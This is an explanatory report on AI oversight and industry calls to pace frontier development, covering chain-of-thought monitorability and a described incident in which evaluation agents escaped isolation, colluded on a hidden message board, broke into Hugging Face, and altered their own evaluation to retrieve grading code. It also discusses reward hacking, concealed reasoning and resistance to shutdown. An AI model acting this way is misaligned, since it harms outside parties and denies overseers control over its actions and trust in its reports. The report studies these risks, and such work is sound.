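Reasoning monitoring matters so much to layered defences because it seemed to let weak overseers supervise a strong model. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers tested this in *CoT Monitoring* by having a language model read o3-mini's reasoning as it worked on programming tasks and look for reward hacking. This could be far more effective than watching only o3-mini's actions and final answers. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could serve as the monitor.

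Researchers from several organisations soon warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that this advantage was "fragile" and might not last. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it, and acknowledged that reasoning monitors, like every other known method of oversight, miss some misbehaviour.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request. This was reassuring for a while, because a model that can't control what it writes will find it hard to hide a plan from anyone reading. But tests of this ability were new. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, and nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for measuring that control did not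 exist yet.

By November, OpenAI's own outlook was worse. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured two abilities that make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. The other is controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the text less trustworthy.

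Different parts of development improve a model's ability to reason silently and its ability to control its reasoning. Models that predict text better after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, are also better at reasoning silently. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The researchers admit that the two abilities are imperfect proxies, because a model that could hide its reasoning may have no tendency to do so.

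Google's accident could be fixed by keeping the penalty away from the reasoning. This decline is harder to fix because it comes from improving models' ability to predict text, which is one of the main ways developers make them more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the connection and calls on all frontier developers to publish how their own models' silent reasoning changes with text prediction, as OpenAI has done.

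The dispute had already reached a released product, OpenAI's Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports safety researchers' view that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 warning and OpenAI's November study, warned against a race into "unmonitorability". He helps lead a company whose products are weakening the safeguard he wants to protect.

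In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reached a similar conclusion about oversight in general. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Some evidence suggests that developers could reverse part of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its answer. This stage doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't practise fooling one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in every case.

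That is encouraging, but informative reasoning could still leave something out. In the full paper, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) list three aims for such training. One is that it should not make a model better at manipulating its reasoning to escape detection. They say no training objective can guarantee this. Leaving the monitor out of training makes the model less likely to learn such manipulation, because it gets no practice at evading a particular monitor.

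Developers can also monitor a model's actions or internal activity, and OpenAI's researchers mention both. It is uncertain whether these methods can replace reasoning monitoring, because the 2025 monitors caught much less when given only actions and answers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, several layers failed together outside a controlled experiment. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with many AI agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, worked together for several days and broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

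Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unsanctioned message board that about 1,200 agents used to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents worked together on goals they could not have achieved alone.

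Some of them also reached OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents built on others' work to run commands on its research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026). The evaluation was itself a safeguard, and a model that can alter its own test can make the evidence developers use to choose other safeguards unreliable.

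At least five kinds of safeguard failed to prevent the break-in. Safety training had not made the agents unwilling to attack a real company. The agents got past both the barriers between them and the barriers around the evaluation. Monitoring failed to stop the operation for days. Hugging Face's own security, which OpenAI did not control, also failed.

These failures were connected. Once the agents could talk to each other, a discovery by one could help all the others, so the breach of one barrier put more pressure on the next. The number of agents would have been a problem even without communication. The three-layer stack described at the start lets through only 0.1% of attempts because its layers are independent. If 700 agents each make one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. Real agents can try again, and the message board meant that one success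 could be enough for all of them.

The incident also makes one of Dung and Mai's conditions look less speculative. Several alignment methods depend on AI systems not colluding, and here hundreds of agents cooperated against their developer's restrictions without anyone asking them to. Dung and Mai worry most about an AI supervisor siding with the AI it supervises, which is not quite what happened here. The agents were also taking a test of their ability to hack, and three people could not have established in six days how often they would do this during ordinary office work.

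OpenAI promised changes to its alignment work, training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. It has since cut its training clusters off from the internet and begun to monitor all research use of its frontier models. These measures address the particular weaknesses the agents used, and OpenAI is sensible to move away from relying on isolation alone.

The new arrangement relies more on monitoring just as one important kind of monitoring is getting harder. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, made this complaint in *Red Alert* (2026), within weeks of the investigation. He points out that OpenAI admitted better monitoring might have prevented the break-in, and that the techniques reportedly behind Astra could make such monitoring difficult or impossible. "Impossible" seems too strong, because a monitor can still watch what an agent does. But OpenAI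 calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases, so losing even part of it would weaken the argument for several other safeguards.

### Systems more capable than their overseers

The agents in July did not need to be cleverer than OpenAI's staff in general. There were many of them, and they had time and a few unfixed weaknesses to exploit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, thinks a system that outclassed its overseers would defeat layered defences altogether.

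Each safeguard depends on an assumption. Human feedback works only if the raters can recognise a good answer. A safety test works only if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, or can't behave differently when it does. Monitoring works only if the monitor can interpret what it observes, and isolation works only if the engineers found the security holes before the model did. An outside auditor relies heavily on the results of the other layers. These assumptions become less safe as the system catches up in capability with the people and tools overseeing it.

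Superior capability is therefore a common cause of failure, as an earthquake is for a reactor. Instead of staying fixed, the shared 5% rises with the capability gap between the system and its overseers, and approaches 100% if the gap is wide enough. Adding more layers designed by the same people would then hardly change the result.

Dung and Mai reach part of this conclusion without sharing MIRI's certainty. They think it plausible that a human judge could not follow a debate between AI systems beyond some level of capability, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans. They also note that every safety method depends on fallible people to write its code and fallible machines to run it.

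MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can test their safeguards only on systems too weak to overpower them. The safeguards then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, under conditions nobody could test, and if they fail, no one will be able to correct the failure. Space probe engineers face a milder version of this problem because they can't repair a probe after launch, and despite long experience they still lose some.

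The argument is strong for layers that depend on outsmarting the model, but weaker for layers that don't. A computer with no network connection stays disconnected however intelligent the program it runs, and an operator can cut the power without understanding anything about the model. MIRI's supporters would reply that a system must affect the world to be worth building, if only by giving people advice, and that the operator needs a reason to cut the power. This is true, but a system that advises a few sceptical engineers has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than one that runs their computers.

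Capability also comes in many kinds, so a model may be better than any human at mathematics and still be poor at judging what a monitor will notice. The 2025 experiment with GPT-4o is direct evidence that a weaker overseer can sometimes catch a stronger model, but it worked because the stronger model wrote its reasoning down. OpenAI's November study comes close to a measured example of MIRI's mechanism, in which rising capability itself weakens a safeguard, though so far the effect is gradual and greater in one layer than in the rest.

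### Learning from each generation

Developers don't generally deny that AI will become more capable than its overseers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague realised they might see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. He calls for stronger safeguards in response. Developers and MIRI disagree about whether people can learn to build those safeguards in time.

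OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, studies how it behaves in real use and improves the safeguards before releasing a more capable one. On this view, there need not be a single leap from harmless systems to unstoppable ones. Each generation is only somewhat stronger than the last, so its failures are mostly small enough to survive and similar enough to future failures to learn from. Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety similarly assumes that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps.

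Safeguards against misuse have become harder to break. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal, or general-purpose, jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, or roughly 40-fold, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

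Jailbreaks are the easier case for this method, though, because the attackers are people, who don't automatically become more capable when a developer releases a new model (although they can use AI to help them). When the danger is misalignment, the attacker is the model, and each new generation strengthens it along with the defences. OpenAI's repairs after its long-running model evaded a scanner are a more relevant success, but a few weeks without incident are limited grounds for confidence in the next generation.

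Learning also takes time, and fast progress leaves less of it. According to a remark posted with *On Google's Safety Plan*, a LessWrong review of Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, progress can be continuous and still very fast. By October 2026, AISI believed that this had begun to happen. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that recent advances have outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while a system is still in development. Iterative deployment was designed to learn from release, so it helps less with a model that causes trouble before release.

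Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve as a partial remedy. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that made resistance less likely. This would shorten the delay between discovering a problem and fixing it. Someone would have to pay to develop the spare method before it was needed.

A company can learn only from failures that it notices. Google found its model's silent shortcuts because its researchers examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. If a model hid its misbehaviour better, its developer would see a clean record and might become less careful.

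Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that companies learn enough even from the failures they see. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with some good practical steps after the break-in, but complains that its technical report showed little self-reflection, especially about how the company makes decisions, its safety culture and its whole approach to alignment. If those were among the causes, better sandboxes and monitors would not fix them, and they could weaken the next set of safeguards too.

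This is a serious objection, though it rests partly on what OpenAI chose to publish, and a company facing legal and public scrutiny may reflect more in private than in a technical report. Mowshowitz also thinks the break-in was almost exactly what safety researchers had predicted, on several levels. He thinks LessWrong readers would have rejected a story with the same events because the humans were too blind and the AIs behaved too much like the ones in the warnings. If he is right, OpenAI could have learned much of this without the incident, and somebody may already have described the next generation's failures too.

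## How did the developers come to call for a coordinated slowdown?

By the summer of 2026, several developers feared that they might not have enough time to learn from each generation of models. They wanted a way for the whole field to slow down together, and none of them proposed to stop alone. Three years earlier, few people had expected the industry to take this position.

### The first calls

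In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the signatories of an open letter asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign. According to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), few people expected companies to slow down voluntarily or governments to make them.

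The 2024 Seoul commitments to publish frontier safety frameworks were easier for companies to accept because each framework covered only its own developer's models. This meant a company could keep its promise whatever its rivals did, but it also meant the commitments gave nobody a way to slow the field.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) mentions a field-wide slowdown in a single sentence. The company wrote that safety research could inform global decisions, such as whether the whole field should slow as it got closer to recursive self-improvement. It didn't say whether the field should slow or who would decide. OpenAI also wanted frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race. But it asked for minimal extra regulation of models about as capable as those that existed then, and reserved close cooperation between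 governments for a future in which superintelligence arrived too fast for ordinary rules.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic went much further on 4 June 2026, when it published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The post made Anthropic the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

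Favaro and Clark begin with Anthropic's growing use of its own models in research and engineering, then describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more computing power doesn't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which they think more likely, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the direction and judge the results. The third is full recursive self-improvement, with progress limited mainly by the supply of computing power.

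Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in that third future. Models might discover solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they found none. The occasional misalignment in today's models might instead compound as each generation built the next, until people lost control. Favaro and Clark add that developers might be unable to build tools that would show which was happening.

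The developers want time, and they think slowing AI development would probably be good if it could work. But they also think a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic therefore wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expects that it would slow or pause too if other developers at or near the frontier did so and there were systems to verify it.

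Anthropic gives up very little by writing this. "Expect" is a forecast of the company's behaviour, which is weaker than a promise, and until someone builds the checking systems, Anthropic can work at full speed without contradicting the post. It did immediately take on the work of researching those systems with others and organising discussions with policymakers, academics, civil society and rival companies.

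Favaro and Clark accept that one lab could pause immediately, but argue that this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, because another company would become the front-runner and the world would still have no process for deciding together what to do. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

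Favaro and Clark worry most about verification. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses general-purpose equipment, and anyone who secretly carried on could take the lead. Even detecting cheating, which is easier than verifying that everyone is complying, would be harder than with other technologies. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but such arms-control regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark don't think there is that much time with AI.

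The strength of the case against pausing alone depends on the purpose of the pause. If the aim is to slow the whole field, Favaro and Clark are right that one company can do little, because close rivals would soon take its place. Competition is then a good reason to want a joint slowdown. But if the company's own model is the danger, stopping work on it helps whatever anyone else does, so competition doesn't justify continuing with a system that its developer can't control. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident had forced the company to pause training, which it could do without a treaty.

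Like Fortune, The Week and Gizmodo overlooked Anthropic's conditions. The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* said Clark was calling for a global freeze, but the remark it quoted was only that the industry has a gas pedal and no brake pedal. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* said Anthropic favoured slowing down "unilaterally", which is nearly the opposite of what the company argued.

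### OpenAI's international organisation

OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit*, four days after Anthropic's post. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that alignment, safety and society's resilience can keep up. They say OpenAI has long wanted such a body and, much like Anthropic, they argue for it because commercial and national rivalry is hard to escape.

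The two companies asked for different things, though. Anthropic focused on how rivals could check one another and said what it expected to do itself. OpenAI wanted an institution, but didn't specify who would belong to it, what powers it would have, or what OpenAI would do if it were asked to slow down.

Altman and Pachocki also list an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. They think that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028 and that alignment research can't advance far enough without such help. OpenAI therefore planned to speed up a process that it thought the world might need to slow.

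Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a proposal in mid-July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted it as the third in five weeks from the head of a leading developer, and said the three shared a diagnosis and "remarkably similar prescriptions". Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. Clark called it excellent and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Testing is much easier to agree on than a slowdown, because a developer can submit a model for testing and still release it on schedule.

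### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several rival developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that society may need the option to slow development to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and nobody yet has the tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier.

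The signatories' only request is that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The government would help develop these tools, but deciding whether to use them would be a separate step. The tools would be for automated AI development, not for AI in general.

The signatories don't ask any company to slow down now. They propose no threshold, deadline or treaty, and they don't promise that they or their employers will do anything. The 2023 letter was far more demanding. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They want to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's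 support.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their endorsements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI believes that AI may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. Anthropic links its support to its June research. The signatories at these two companies were not defying their managers, so the statement is weaker evidence that staff were independently alarmed, but better evidence of what the companies were willing to accept.

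### Who signed

The list opened with 1,134 names, the figure in The Next Web's headline *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had grown to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026) and later reached 1,386. Three quarters of that growth came in the first five days.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, shows where the signatories worked and that 267 of them were anonymous. The last column below comes from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask divided slightly later counts by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

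| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the list | Estimated share of the employer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| All others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

Nearly half of the support therefore came from the company that had made the same argument in June. Trask's percentages are rough. The one for Google appears to divide signatories from the whole company by the staff of Google DeepMind alone, which would make it too high. People who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree, since they may not have seen the statement or may have worried about their jobs. The list also isn't a poll of AI researchers, since it includes a recruiter and several salespeople.

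The signatories' seniority is more striking than their number. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Amodei was the only chief executive of a large developer among the leading names. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, seem to have joined after the first day. These people know better than almost anyone how close automated research is. Their companies also benefit when investors believe it is close, although asking for government restraints would be an odd way to attract investment.

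The statement came four days after Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied them to back it. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign it. Supporting open-weight models is compatible with calling for a slowdown as long as open models stay well behind the frontier. If one caught up, its developer could not recall it, and slowing everyone else down would achieve much less.

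### What the signatories disagree about

By the end of the first day, seventy people had added personal comments, all of which akrolsmir copied. The commenters disagree about how urgent a slowdown is. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who works on pretraining there, feels "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, calls pacing heavy-handed and potentially extreme, and thinks it may never be necessary. She still wants the tools for it, because nobody can safely invent them in the middle of a crisis.

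Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic writes that slowing down should not mean less research and development, and that the industry should shift more of its effort to safety. A government that followed Atwood's advice might never impose any limits.

They also disagree about who should be in charge. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks voluntary commitments are not enough and wants binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because of concerns about regulatory capture (companies bending rules to their own advantage) and what governments might do with such powerful technology. Luke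 Drago of Thinking Machines objects that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands.

Alex Zhao of OpenAI expects coordination among American labs to be feasible but is far more worried about the geopolitical race with China. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google believes that China has shown a desire to work together on safety, and wants to take up the offer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, suggested on social media that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

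Only about 6% of the early signatories left a comment, so the comments don't show how common each view is. But they do show that the signatories agree on very little beyond the text. The signatories agree that competition stops anyone from slowing down alone and that the first step is to build the tools, though some would use those tools at once and others hope never to need them.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the wording covers up a more serious disagreement. In a clause-by-clause review quoted by Mowshowitz, Soares objects that "address emerging risks" could mean either fixing today's sandbox escapes or preventing AI from replacing humanity. He adds that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it because it allowed people who agreed on preparation, but not on the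 size of the danger, to sign. That was probably a good compromise for the organisers, but it makes a signature weak evidence of how much danger the signatory sees.

### From whether to slow to when

Pressure on the companies grew in early September. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and admitting that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

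Without waiting for a joint agreement, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (6 September) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He wants developers' safety frameworks to become mandatory standards for continuing development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

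But Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That is a little harsh, since Pachocki warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, and a developer can train a better defender without training at full speed. However, he doesn't explain how anyone would distinguish a model that defenders need from one that a company merely wants, so a company could justify any new model as necessary for defence.

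OpenAI's policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), followed three days later. In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, commits the company to pushing for mandatory national safety rules, supporting state laws until Congress acts, and working with other labs on voluntary standards even without government support. He also promises that the company will argue for compatible international standards on when and how development should slow or stop. He writes that safety should come first if developers can't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities.

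OpenAI's position changed considerably in ten months. In November 2025 it raised the question of whether the field should slow, and in June it wanted an organisation that could make this possible. By September it was asking for rules about when to slow, though it had not yet proposed any. Lehane writes that full recursive self-improvement is not happening and that "we" should not pursue it unless it can be safe, but he doesn't give a measurement that would show a company had come too close. He also reserves OpenAI's own slowdowns for cases of unacceptable risk, whereas Pachocki hoped they would become routine.

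On 12 September, Amodei published an essay with a plan for pacing, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had each supported it online. Their replies were short posts, though *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the exchange as the four biggest labs endorsing a slower pace. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier but said this didn't mean stopping. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026), he expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could otherwise be, which a few extra weeks of safety checks might satisfy.

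Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have been trying to avoid a harsher crackdown. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted Congress to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture. Politics may well explain why four rivals spoke on the same Saturday, but it is a worse explanation for OpenAI's question in November 2025 and the two June documents, which came before the break-in and the worst of the political pressure.

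### The other developers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed from the start. In the week of the July statement, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor reported. In September he said each company was responsible for the safety of its own technology, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He reasons that market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

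Zuckerberg accepts that AI companies could pause development over safety concerns, but he objects to their doing it together (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that plaintiffs now use a similar argument in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals.

His faith in the market is reasonable for failures that customers notice, such as an assistant that deletes their files. The market works less well when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer choosing a safer model, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

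Meta's refusal became more important in October, when its Muse models reached the frontier. Forlini (2026) argues in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that this ends any hope of pacing, since a coordinated effort fails if one party won't comply. That conclusion is too strong, because a government could compel a company that won't comply voluntarily. Meta's refusal does create a problem for Anthropic, which expects to pause only if other developers at or near the frontier do. Favaro and Clark don't specify whether that means all of them. If it does, Meta could keep the condition from ever being met.

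Google DeepMind's support comes mainly from individuals. Hassabis backed the direction of Amodei's essay, and Legg and other senior staff signed the July statement. But the day after the statement's release, Mowshowitz listed only OpenAI and Anthropic as corporate endorsers. He also found Musk's company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), "conspicuously missing" from the signatures. Musk's agreement with Amodei was therefore a surprise. But he had signed the 2023 letter, so it was a smaller surprise than Berkowitz suggests in writing that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls.

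Nadella's praise for Hassabis's proposal in July does not commit Microsoft to slowing down. No employee of Mistral, the French developer, or of any Chinese developer is among the twenty names at the top of the July statement. Their absence is poor evidence of what these developers think, since engineers in Paris or Hangzhou would not normally petition the US government. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, but the ministry speaks for the government, not for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

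The table separates what each company has said from what its leaders and staff have said for themselves.

| Developer | Company statement | Leaders, personally | Staff signatures on 28 July | Silence or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed the July statement; expects to pause if others verifiably do | Amodei, Clark, Kaplan and other co-founders signed | 533 | None |
| OpenAI | Endorsed the July statement; wants international standards for when to slow or stop | Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen signed; Altman backed pacing in a post | 330 | None |
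| Google | Not among the early endorsers | Legg signed; Hassabis backed the direction of Amodei's essay | 191 | Silent as a company at the July launch |
| Meta | Not among the early endorsers | Chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Song signed; Zuckerberg opposes a joint slowdown | 62 | Open refusal by its chief executive |
| xAI | Not among the early endorsers | Musk agreed with Amodei in a post | Conspicuously missing, according to Mowshowitz | Staff silent in July |
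| Microsoft | Signed the open-weights letter, which is not about pacing | Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal | At least 1 | Position on slowing unclear |
| Mistral and Chinese developers | Position unclear | None among the leading signatories | Few, if any | Absence from a US petition is not evidence of silence |

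## How do the developers' plans for pacing AI progress differ?

Amodei and OpenAI both want to pace AI development, but they would limit different things. Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. OpenAI proposes ceilings on model capability that developers could raise as their safeguards improved. A company could observe the waiting period and still build a model above the ceiling, or stay below the ceiling and use a new model to help build the next one the day after training it.

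### Amodei's change of view

Puel recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026) that, eight months before calling for a slowdown, Amodei thought one was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue developing AI if democracies held back. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He wanted to begin with transparency laws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

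By June, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to aircraft and drugs, and proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. This would keep dangerous models off the market, but it would not slow a company whose models kept passing.

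In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for going further in September. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He calls this recursive self-improvement, although people were still directing the work. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't treat the break-in as one company's failure, because Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

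Amodei also thinks developers could use extra time better now than in 2023. When people proposed a pause that year, he saw no good answer to what anyone would do with it. Models then could not act coherently in the world and could do little deception or hacking. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

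This is a good argument for doing more research on today's models, but a weaker one for building stronger models in the meantime. If current models are as rich a source of insight as Amodei thinks, researchers could study them for a long time without needing anything more capable. He has separate reasons for continuing. He expects enormous benefits, particularly in medicine, and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build powerful AI first. In November he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He has changed his mind only about slowing down, which he now thinks developers can coordinate without giving up the American lead.

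In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models doesn't obviously lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI were powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. The more dangerous a Chinese lead would be, the less time democracies can spend on safety, which limits how much Amodei can ask for.

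### The three steps

Under the first step of Amodei's September plan, every frontier developer would admit a team of embedded evaluators to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and to report incidents. The evaluators would also help assess the alignment of training processes and finished models. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. He regards this step as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for anyone else. He wants governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

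In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third step is for governments. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, and Amodei sets out a ladder of possible agreements with them:

1. a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI
2. shared testing of models before release
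3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement

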